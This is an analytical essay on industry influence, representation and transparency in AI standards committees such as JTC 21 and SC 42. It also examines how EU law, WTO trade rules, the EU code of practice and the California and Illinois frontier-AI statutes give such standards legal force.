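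A committee can reduce the problem by keeping short-lived material out of the main text. For example, a formal standard could require testing and refer to a method that an outside institute maintains. The committee then has to choose which version of the method applies. If it names a fixed version, the method goes out of date along with the standard. If it always accepts the latest version, the institute can change a requirement without a vote, and countries that spent years negotiating the standard may refuse to give it that power. They might accept automatic updates to test questions but insist on a vote before anyone changes the pass mark.

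## Who takes part and whose interests shape the text

If countries require a vote before anyone changes a pass mark, each has an equal say in the result. But the people who represent a country on a standards committee usually work for another organisation. Standards bodies don't pay their experts, so the employer covers the salary, the travel and usually a membership fee. The organisations with the most money and the most to gain can therefore send the most people.

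For her doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) studied this from inside JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. She joined the French national body in 2023 and attended working group meetings. In 2024 she and a colleague interviewed 16 of the committee's experts, who came from large technology companies, small firms, universities, consumer groups and public authorities. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) puts the committee's membership at more than 1,000, so the interviews are better evidence of what can happen on the committee than of how common it is.

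### One company in several delegations

A multinational company can place employees in the national bodies of several countries. These bodies set their own entry rules, and one of Gornet's interviewees said that speaking the language of the meetings is usually enough to join. The company can then argue for the same position in each country. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described the same practice in ISO and IEC.

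One expert who presented a proposal told Gornet that seven people from different countries objected to it within ten seconds. All seven worked for the same company, under the same team leader. Two other interviewees had seen similar behaviour.

Consensus is hard to judge when committee leaders don't know who employs the experts. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the leaders must decide whether an objector speaks for an important part of the interests concerned. A chair who knew that the seven objections came from people with the same employer could reasonably treat them as one interest, but without that knowledge they look like broad opposition from seven countries. At JTC 21's plenary meetings, experts must display their names and countries but don't have to display their employers. The expert who described the seven objections thought that pointing out a shared employer could breach the code of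 conduct.

Most of JTC 21's working groups now ask experts to disclose their employers, but consultants can still name their consulting firm without naming the client. Gornet's interviewees said that Chinese companies often hire consultants for this work and that American companies do too.

A formal ballot is harder to control. SC 42 had 51 participating members in November 2025, by Hennessy and Mügge's count. If all of them voted, a company would need to win over 13 national committees to defeat a draft international standard, and most of those committees probably include its competitors.

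Abstentions give the remaining voters more influence. Roberts and Ziosi heard that members from the Global South often abstain because they take less part in the work. If 15 of the 51 abstained, the draft would need 27 votes to pass instead of 39, and 10 votes against would defeat it instead of 13.

In 2022, the EU tried to limit corporate voting on standards. Under its law, only delegates of national bodies can now make decisions on standards requested by the Commission. The Commission was mainly worried about ETSI, which companies can join directly. It complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes there than the bodies representing all stakeholders. The rule does not restrict companies that work through the national bodies.

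### What time and money buy

One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid Big Tech representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Eighty is surely an exaggeration, but even 40 hours would be eight times what the civil society experts struggle to find. Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is more than half of the 36 months a project normally has to reach the approval stage.

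People with more time can also wear the others down. One of Gornet's interviewees said that an expert who wants to stop a standard can spend three hours on a single paragraph, and nobody is allowed to tell them to be quiet. If enough others get fed up and leave, the group never finishes the text.

Companies that can't stop a standard may try to keep it vague. Interviewees from universities, consumer groups and small firms said large companies remove important words from drafts and argue that the field is too immature for measurements. Small firms often want specific instructions, and they may suffer most if no usable standard appears, because large companies can afford other ways to show they comply with the law.

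But a vague clause does not prove that a company has captured the committee. Parts of the field are immature, and some of Gornet's interviewees from outside industry also preferred general requirements. Some of them thought the technology was not ready for strict rules, and others did not want a standards committee settling moral questions. Academic computer scientists were more likely to ask for technical detail.

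Large companies defend their role by pointing to the knowledge and staff they contribute, and some of their critics partly agree. The head of a small firm wanted multinationals moved out of the national bodies and treated as separate countries, each with one voice, but conceded that the national delegations would lose people who know the procedures and get things done. This critic also had partly commercial motives, and described standards work as "indirect business development" because a standard that uses a firm's concepts makes its product easier to sell.

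The argument from expertise is weaker for frontier AI. Roberts and Ziosi heard that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from formal standards work. These companies had not traditionally taken part and had little reason to learn the procedures, since their models work without shared standards. Google and Microsoft were already involved in 2019, so some frontier developers do contribute. But a committee with too many company employees can still have too few people who have tested the most capable models.

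### Two counts of the same committee

Gornet looked up the employers of everyone registered with JTC 21's working group on foundational and societal aspects. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent experts a questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission later reported the main result. The two counts seem inconsistent.

| | Gornet's count | The committee's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
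| People covered | 218 registered members of one working group | Experts across JTC 21's working groups |
| How it classified them | Gornet looked up each person's main employer | Experts answered for themselves |
| Main result | About three-quarters from outside government and universities | More than half from civil society, public authorities, universities or independent |

Both could be roughly right. Gornet's three-quarters includes consumer groups, trade unions and staff of the standards bodies, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the members represent industry. Her narrower figure, almost a third, is more informative because it counts only members employed by transnational companies, including the largest technology firms. She counts freelance consultants as private sector, but they might have answered "independent" in the questionnaire. The Commission also gave no response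 rate, and people with a strong interest in inclusiveness may have been more likely to reply.

Neither count measures influence. Gornet cautions that many registered members only monitor the work and alert their employers when something important comes up. A record of which employers' amendments ended up in the final text would be much better evidence, but outsiders cannot compile one because the working documents are confidential.

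The membership was also concentrated in a few countries. France had 49 of the 218 members, and France, Germany, Britain and Italy together had almost half. Each country still has a single national position in the committee, but working groups reach consensus among experts, and a country with more experts can follow more drafts and submit more comments.

Organisations representing small firms and trade unions hold some of the important positions alongside large companies. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. That group produced EN 18286, the first standard to gain legal effect under the AI Act. ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads the task group on inclusiveness. Group leaders organise the discussion and cannot dictate the text, but their role is more than symbolic.

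Both organisations receive EU money for standards work, as do ANEC, which represents consumers, and ECOS, which represents environmental groups. According to the European Commission, the average annual grants are €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. The total, about €4.2 million a year, has to cover their standards work on every subject, not just AI. ECOS seems to monitor the AI work without contributing much to the technical discussions.

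These four groups have a right to join European committees but need permission to join international ones. Hennessy and Mügge note that some ISO and IEC committees have refused liaison requests from ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards. The need for permission also affects Europe, because JTC 21 can adopt texts from SC 42. About 20 of the 82 standards that SC 42 had published or was developing overlapped with the European programme. European consumer and labour groups may therefore have no say until much of the bargaining is over.

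### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the employers of experts who write harmonised standards, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also asked for a better balance of interests. In September 2025 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and sent the Commission 13 questions about how it supervises JTC 21.

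The European Commission replied that it had no official figures on the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. The Commission therefore could not have published the list, even though the standards will help determine how companies comply with a law on fundamental rights.

Much of the dispute concerns when a standard becomes part of the law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because of their legal effects. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same principle should apply to drafting. The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC,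 which sell standards through their national members.

EN 18286 gained that legal effect in October 2026. By the Commission's own reasoning, there is now a public interest in seeing the standard's text. But people can see it only once it is too late to influence it, and they still have no right to learn who argued for which clause.

Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good argument against banning people with conflicts, but not against requiring them to disclose their employers and clients. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

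CEN and CENELEC defended their procedure by pointing out that anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national member during the public enquiry. For AI, they had also gone further than usual, with a dedicated website and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers. As further checks, the Commission cited its seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21 and the ability of governments and the European Parliament to object to a standard after publication.

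These measures give outsiders a real chance to find mistakes in a draft, but are less useful for finding what a company has kept out of it. A consumer group can criticise a weak clause on testing, but it may never learn that somebody proposed a stronger one or who opposed it. Gornet reports that members of JTC 21 proposed recording their meetings, or at least the plenaries, and that the committee rejected the idea by consensus.

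### Should the Commission write the contested standards?

Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want to take some subjects away from the standards bodies. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their two-track proposal.

CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep standards that mainly help products work together or provide minimum protection for health and safety. The Commission would oversee the rest through "common specifications", technical rules that it can adopt itself. These would be standards on subjects that affect many groups in different settings, especially where a provider's interests conflict with other people's or where protecting those people causes serious political disagreement. Yeung considers JTC 21's AI standards a good example.

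Yeung and Shaw mainly argue that formal openness does not make up for unequal resources. Companies with more staff can shape a standard to suit themselves, and the people it is supposed to protect then bear the risk to their privacy or their right to equal treatment. Few firms will ignore a harmonised standard, because following it gives them a presumption of compliance. Yeung and Shaw therefore want open public deliberation before anyone settles the text.

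A public authority can make judgements that a standards body has avoided. The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because "risk" means fundamentally different things in the two texts. A company could be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 and still not meet the Act's requirement.

But the Commission needed about a dozen officials just to review JTC 21's drafts, and writing a standard takes more work than reviewing one. It would also still depend on companies for technical knowledge, and those companies could lobby the Commission instead of the committee. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Hennessy and Mügge add that too much intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation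 as a whole.

The two tracks are also difficult to apply to catastrophic risk. A standard that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon seems to belong on the first track because it protects health and safety. But deciding how much risk to accept for a more useful model is politically contentious, which suggests the second. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that someone still needs to work out the criteria for choosing between the tracks. No worldwide equivalent of the Commission exists to take over SC 42's contested projects.

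### Research institutions under the same tests

Most research institutions would do worse than JTC 21 on representation. STREAM's eight authors, for example, chose their own reviewers. UC Berkeley, RAND and the Center for the Governance of AI are all American or British. Governments elsewhere have no vote on what these institutions publish, and trade unions have no reserved place on their author teams.

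Research institutions do better at showing who wrote the text. STREAM names its authors, whereas experts in the formal bodies agree to write anonymously. One academic told Gornet that standards should list their contributors, as research papers do. Another expert objected that a standard should represent a whole sector and not a few individuals. That principle is reasonable, but anonymity makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the sector was represented.

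Funding disclosures are useful but often give little detail. A reader who learns that gifts from supporters paid for RAND's European proposal still doesn't know which risks those donors care about most. A donor who sells no AI products may still have strong views on whether standards should focus on bias, cyberattacks or loss of control.

If one foundation funded five groups that all endorsed the same draft, the endorsements would look independent but might reflect the funder's priorities. The groups could still be right, and the funder may have chosen groups that already agreed with each other. But a committee would need to know about the shared funding before treating the endorsements as five separate opinions.

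University researchers also work with companies. In the acknowledgements of a thesis that heavily criticises corporate influence, Gornet thanks people at IDEMIA, which sells biometric systems, for taking part in a research project. This is no reason to distrust the thesis, and readers can weigh the connection because Gornet disclosed it.

Interests are harder to assess when people change employers. AISI's chief technology officer, for example, used to work at OpenAI. An OpenAI employee on a committee would have an obvious interest, but a researcher who used to work there, owns shares in the company or hopes to be hired by it might have a similar one. Bak-Coleman criticised the AI Evaluator Forum's rules for missing several interests of this kind.

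A conflict of interest does limited harm while a draft is only a suggestion, but it matters more once a formal body adopts the text. Authors who offer a finished document to SC 42 already have to settle copyright and patent questions. Asking them to also list their funders, recent employers and any shares in AI developers would add very little work.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Disclosure matters less for questions whose answers other people can check. An auditor from a company that sells hiring software and one from a trade union should calculate the same ratio of women's to men's selection rates. If one gets a different figure, the other can find the mistake.

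No calculation can prove that the American four-fifths rule sets the right threshold, because that depends on how a society weighs equal treatment against other aims. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees claimed that Britain's equality laws would forbid the rule. This is one person's remark, not a court ruling, but it illustrates the difficulty. An international standard could specify how to calculate the ratio and let each country decide what ratio is acceptable.

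Tests for dangerous capabilities raise the same two questions. Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that releasing a model would cause a disaster. Let *H* be the harm from that disaster and *C* the cost of holding back a model that would have been safe. If a decision-maker only compares expected losses, holding the model back is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*,  or  *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

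Suppose testers put *p* at 5%. A government that considers the disaster 99 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should hold the model back, because its threshold is 1%. A government that considers it nine times as bad has a threshold of 10% and should allow the release. The two governments agree about the test but differ over how to compare lost lives with delayed medicines or lost profits.

Whoever estimates *p* needs access to the model, technical skill and a method that others can repeat. Government AI institutes are probably best placed to lead this work, with universities and non-profits checking the methods where they can get access. Developers have essential evidence, but they shouldn't be the only people to judge it. Voting is of little use here because approval, even by 51 countries, doesn't improve a test's ability to detect a hazard.

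Wide participation can still improve the factual work. A small team may test a model only in English and miss dangerous answers in other languages. Testers also make value judgements when they decide which hazards to look for and which groups of people to compare. People who would be harmed may notice an omission that a specialist would miss.

Choosing the threshold requires a different kind of authority, because it means deciding for everyone how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Neither eight researchers nor a company's safety team has that authority. SC 42 has a better claim because every country can join, but its experts are appointed for their technical knowledge, and many work for companies. Its procedure also favours technical objections over a simple judgement that a risk is too high. Hennessy and Mügge argue similarly that deciding how much bias is acceptable lies beyond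 a standards body's expertise.

Standards bodies often avoid the problem by not setting a threshold, as in ISO/IEC 42001. One of Gornet's interviewees defended this as a way to keep the standard from becoming obsolete, but it lets the company that profits from releasing the system choose the threshold.

Elected governments and legislatures have the strongest claim to choose the threshold, since voters can remove them. For hiring software, each country can set its own threshold, because most of the people affected live under its laws. This works less well for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because a lenient threshold in one country would endanger people in every other country, who had no vote on it.

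## What makes a standard bind

Once a government has chosen a threshold, someone still has to make developers comply with it. SC 42 can publish a standard but can't punish a company that ignores it. An enforcer has to control something the company wants, such as access to a market, a contract or a defence in court. Some enforcers can only use documents that a formal body has approved, but many can use any document they choose.

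### Where the force comes from

| Source of force | How it works | Does a formal body have to approve the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute requires firms to follow the text or rewards them for it | Only if the statute makes this a condition |
| Trade rules | Governments base their product rules on international standards | In practice, probably yes |
| Procurement | A buyer writes the text into its contracts | Usually not, but some public buyers must prefer formal standards |
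| Certification | An auditor checks a firm against the text | No |
| Liability | A firm cites the text in court as evidence that it took care | No, though approval probably helps |
| Insurance | An insurer offers better terms to firms that follow the text | No |

In US Department of Defense procurement, according to Cihon, individual project managers decide whether to use a standard. A manager who wants one cites it in the request for proposals, includes it in the contract and later judges the contractor's work against it. The department does this with ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a standard for engineering complex systems, and managers can remove the parts that don't suit their project.

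A buyer could use a contract to make a standard binding even if no formal body has approved it. For example, a defence ministry could require an AI developer to meet the SL5 security standard. If the developer protected every copy of the model's weights to this standard, the contract would also reduce the risk of theft for everyone else. Public buyers in the EU have less freedom because they must draw on European or international standards where these exist.

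Certification doesn't depend on a formal body either. The Forest Stewardship Council, a private organisation, has rules for sustainably sourced paper, and outside certifiers check compliance through the supply chain. This works because the requirements are precise enough to audit and some customers care about the label.

The evidence on liability and insurance is thinner. Cihon says that standards can protect firms in lawsuits and lower their premiums, but he relies mainly on a student thesis he co-wrote about cyber security certification. A court might well treat a widely used standard from a non-profit as evidence of what a careful developer does. Insurers, however, usually set prices from past claims, and they have none for AI catastrophes. Any discount would also have to be large, since saving $2 million in premiums won't by itself persuade a developer to comply with a security standard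 that costs $50 million.

### What the world trade agreement requires

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) limits governments' use of product rules to keep out foreign goods. It requires members to use international standards where these exist and are effective and appropriate. This applies to both compulsory regulations and voluntary national standards. Governments must notify other members of their rules, and a member that objects can start a dispute.

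The duty covers existing rules as well as new ones. Suppose a country requires its own robustness test for AI in medical equipment, and SC 42 later publishes a different test. Another country could then challenge the national test. But the agreement doesn't require governments to regulate, so one with no rules on medical AI would not have to introduce SC 42's test.

This could hurt safety as well as help it. If SC 42 published a weak standard, a country with a stricter law might have to defend it. The country would have good arguments because, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, Article 2.4 has broad exceptions for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Countries' rules therefore still differ in practice. A government can also act on urgent safety, health, environmental or national security problems if it immediately notifies the WTO and justifies the measure.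 A ban on models that help people make biological weapons would surely fit one of these exceptions.

Formal disputes are rare. For 2015, Cihon reports about 25,000 notices of national rules, 473 concerns and six disputes. Some governments may have changed their rules after an informal complaint, so the small number of disputes doesn't prove that the agreement is ineffective. But Cihon notes that few disputes under it have been resolved successfully.

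The agreement's scope is a bigger problem for AI. It covers only products and their related processes, and scholars disagree about whether that includes software with no physical form. Alberto Oddenino argues that the agreement could apply to cyber security standards because the committee that oversees it has discussed them. Sam Fleuter argues that WTO rules treat digital products as services, which would put them outside the agreement.

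Trade law should cover an AI controller inside an industrial robot, since the robot is a product. It might not cover a chatbot that customers use over the internet. It almost certainly doesn't cover a training run that never leads to a sale, so it is no help with a standard for safe research, one of the two standards Cihon most wanted.

It is also unclear whose standards count. Roberts and Ziosi describe ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as formally recognised by the WTO, but Cihon notes that the TBT agreement doesn't define international standards bodies. The IEEE declared in 2017 that it followed the WTO's principles for such bodies, but nobody had tested that claim when Cihon wrote two years later. The case for recognising a text by eight researchers who chose their own reviewers as an international standard would be much weaker.

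### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act gives standards more direct legal force than the trade agreement does. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk, for example, but doesn't define the methods, as Amirifar and Collot point out in *Bridging legislation and innovation*. Both work for CEN and CENELEC, which are writing standards to fill such gaps.

A company that sells hiring software can develop its own method and defend it, or follow a harmonised standard. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) explains that following the standard brings the presumption of conformity, which reverses the burden of proof, so the company no longer has to prove that its method is good enough. For some high-risk systems, following harmonised standards also lets a provider assess itself instead of using an outside assessor.

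The standards remain voluntary. Pouget and colleagues note that a company may rely on its own reading of the law, with help from legal opinions or industry guides, which may be available sooner and suit its situation better. But Gornet and Maxwell think most companies have little real choice, because proving compliance another way costs more and takes longer. They cite *Fra.bo* (2012), in which the EU's Court of Justice dealt with standards that were compulsory in practice. In *James Elliott* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

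Gornet and Maxwell don't think this system can certify respect for fundamental rights. Whether an AI system has violated someone's rights depends on the circumstances, and a judge has to decide. An employer could use software that follows every clause of a bias standard and still discriminate against a particular applicant. The presumption is safer for a physical hazard that a laboratory can measure.

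Only the three official European bodies can write harmonised standards. SC 42's texts can gain this legal effect if the European bodies adopt them, which is common in other fields. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC. But the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, so approval by ISO and IEC does not guarantee legal force in Europe.

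### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the EU produced a code of practice with thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs. The European Commission opened the drafting in September 2024 and published the final text on 10 July 2025. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups.

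| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
| Who drafts it | Experts in JTC 21 | Independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who approves it | National bodies vote, then the Commission decides whether to cite it | The Commission and a board of member states assess whether it is adequate |
| Drafting time | 38 months from the Commission's request to the adoption of EN 18286 | Just over nine months |
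| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without the presumption |
| What a provider must do if it doesn't use the document | Show compliance another way | Show compliance another way |

The Act had called for the code by 2 May 2025, so it was about ten weeks late, a short delay compared with JTC 21's. The delay was shorter partly because the chairs could settle the text after consultation without asking national bodies to vote. They also wrote for far fewer companies and could use the safety policies that leading developers had already published.

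Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, and it has to find its own way of showing the Commission that it does.

Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, providers can rely on the code until a harmonised standard is available. Following that standard would give them a presumption of conformity, which is stronger than reliance on the code. In July 2025, Pouget and colleagues reported that the Commission's first request for standards covered only high-risk systems and that the Commission might request others later.

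The safety and security chapter is closer to Cihon's process standard than ISO/IEC 42001 is. It applies to the most advanced models and requires their developers to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But the chairs set no common limits on these risks, so developers still define their own risk levels and explain why they consider a given level acceptable.

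The code is the closest real test of whether experts outside a standards body can write rules with legal effect, and the experts who drafted it did so quickly. But a university or non-profit would need a legislature's help to repeat this. The Act had provided for a code before the experts began, the Commission organised the drafting, and Commission officials enforce the Act. Without this support, the chairs would have produced a good best-practice guide that Meta could have ignored with no legal consequences.

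### What California and Illinois refer to

American states have no equivalent of a harmonised standard for frontier AI. Their laws refer to broad classes of documents and leave developers or auditors to choose among them.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk if they and their affiliates together have yearly revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't define these three terms or name any document.

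This requirement is weaker than the Governor of California (2025) suggested in summarising it as a duty to describe how a company "has incorporated" standards and best practices. Under the statute's wording, a developer could arguably comply by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided not to use it.

A promise to use a standard has more force, because the law also requires the developer to comply with its own framework. If a company writes that it will report tests in line with STREAM and then doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. STREAM would then bind that company even though no formal body had approved it, but this also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

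The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, following a rule costs a developer $50 million more than the developer gains from it. Even if the state caught every violation, it would have to prove more than 50 of them before fines alone made compliance worthwhile. The law is probably better at making companies explain themselves than at forcing them to take expensive precautions.

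SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 refer to outside documents in several ways.

| Provision | Documents | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, safety framework | National and international standards, and industry-consensus best practices | The developer must describe its approach to using them |
| SB 53, incident reporting | A federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state designates | A developer that chooses this option and meets the document's terms complies with the state's reporting rules |
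| SB 53, yearly review of definitions | Widely accepted national and international standards | A state department takes them into account when it recommends changes |
| SB 315, audits | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | The auditor must work consistently with them |

The incident-reporting clause could make federal guidance binding. Once a developer declares that it will follow a designated document, it violates the state law if it fails to meet that document's terms. The document must be at least roughly as strict as California's own rules, which allow 15 days to report a serious incident and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. NIST or another agency could therefore write guidance that has legal force in California without sending it to SC 42.

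The yearly review gives SC 42 a more limited way to influence the law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update terms such as "frontier model", and it has to consider similar thresholds in international standards. If SC 42 published a better measure than computing power, it could affect which companies the law covers, though the legislature would still have to make the change.

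SB 53 also covers work that trade law does not. It applies to a developer as soon as training begins, and a large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months. Cihon had worried that no customer would demand safe conduct in research, and California now applies some of that pressure. Congress could remove it, however, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

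Illinois went further in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The yearly audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check whether the company meets its duties under the act and assess its internal controls.

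Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An earlier version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's site also banned making an auditor's payment depend on the result and required the report to describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

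The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, which has established rules that frontier AI auditing lacks. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that a state senator complained an early draft would have let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. Legislators then added conditions on who could do the work. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without established national standards or certifications.

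TechNet's objection is fair, though its members have an interest in avoiding audits. Several texts could fill the gap by 2028. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for auditors of AI management systems, but it wasn't written to judge the safety of frontier models. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 covers independence and access. California may produce something more specific, since its governor signed a law in September 2026 on standards for the organisations that would verify AI systems. The Illinois test is whether auditors generally accept a text, so a non-profit's document could qualify if enough auditors used it.

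Even a good auditing standard would leave the same gap as ISO/IEC 42001, because the act lets each developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### Who uses the standards

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that few companies adopt international AI standards. They named ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception that companies were beginning to use, and the study cites Anthropic and the Indian technology company Infosys as sources for this. Nobody publishes data on which companies have adopted which standards, so we can't tell from these examples how common adoption is. Companies also have good reason to advertise a certificate but no reason to announce that they decided against getting one.

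ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, shows how far a management standard can spread. By 2017, Cihon reports, firms in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates. Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Tencent had adopted ISO security standards for their cloud services. But ISO/IEC 27001 had been available for 12 years by then, while ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, has existed for only three. Business customers also have an obvious reason to ask whether a cloud company will protect their data.

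Large customers can make their suppliers adopt a standard. If a retailer buys 30% of a supplier's $100 million of goods, the supplier will probably pay $1 million for a certificate to keep $30 million in sales. A customer that buys 0.5% can withhold only $500,000, which is less than the certificate costs. Roberts and Ziosi think few of AI developers' customers are large enough to insist on a certificate, because developers sell general-purpose models to customers in every industry.

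The interviewees also worried that a certificate for a language model could lose its value soon after an auditor issued it, because developers keep changing the model. Some thought it might be better to certify the organisation, as auditors do under ISO/IEC 42001. That certificate lasts longer, but a customer learns less from it about the model they are using.

Overlapping documents were another reason for low uptake, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. This is a drawback of doing early standards work in many places, and it gets worse when a law such as SB 53 accepts standards and best practices without ranking them.

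Formally approved standards can still be confusing, because ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both cover how an organisation manages its AI work. A company that sells high-risk systems in Europe and wants a certificate for customers elsewhere may need both. Roberts and Ziosi expect voluntary international standards to diverge somewhat from the European ones, which companies in practice have to follow. They are unsure whether companies will use the European standards outside Europe.

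### Whether global reach requires a formal body

Cihon favoured SC 42 largely because ISO standards had more ways to spread. He found national regulations that required ISO standards but none that required the IEEE's. The argument is strongest for products that many firms make in many countries. A manufacturer of AI-controlled machinery benefits if dozens of governments accept the same test. Trade rules encourage governments to do so, and no non-profit could easily arrange it.

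Frontier AI involves far fewer firms. A rule that binds OpenAI, Anthropic and Google affects models that people use worldwide, whichever legislature wrote it. The EU code and the laws of California and Illinois rely on control over access to a large market or over the companies themselves, and none of them needed SC 42's approval. A company that has already changed how it tests or secures a model for one of these laws will often find it cheaper to use the same process everywhere.

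A company that has to follow a strict rule in one jurisdiction may want its competitors to face the same costs. Cihon gives the example of DuPont, which lobbied for a worldwide agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States restricted them. A treaty then extended the restrictions to other countries. A company subject to a testing rule in California could similarly help spread it to other jurisdictions, but it could equally lobby for a weaker federal law.

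The formal bodies' legal power in Europe also comes from legislation. Hennessy and Mügge distinguish between authority the EU grants, and can take back, and authority an organisation already has, which the EU only enlists. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can write harmonised standards because an EU regulation recognises them. The EU gave a different group of experts a similar, if weaker, role when it set up the code of practice. Other legislatures could do the same.

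A standard can gain global reach without a formal body, through contracts, private certification or laws that accept best practice. For trade rules and some public purchasing, a formal body is more or less necessary. When there are only a few developers, requirements in one large market can influence them more than a voluntary international standard can.

But a market can only influence companies that want to sell there. A Chinese developer that stays out of Europe and the United States could ignore the code and both state laws. An SC 42 standard wouldn't bind it automatically either, because China can vote for a text without requiring its companies to follow it. The Chinese government would have to put the standard into its own rules, which would probably be easier with a text its delegates had helped to negotiate than with one from the EU or California.
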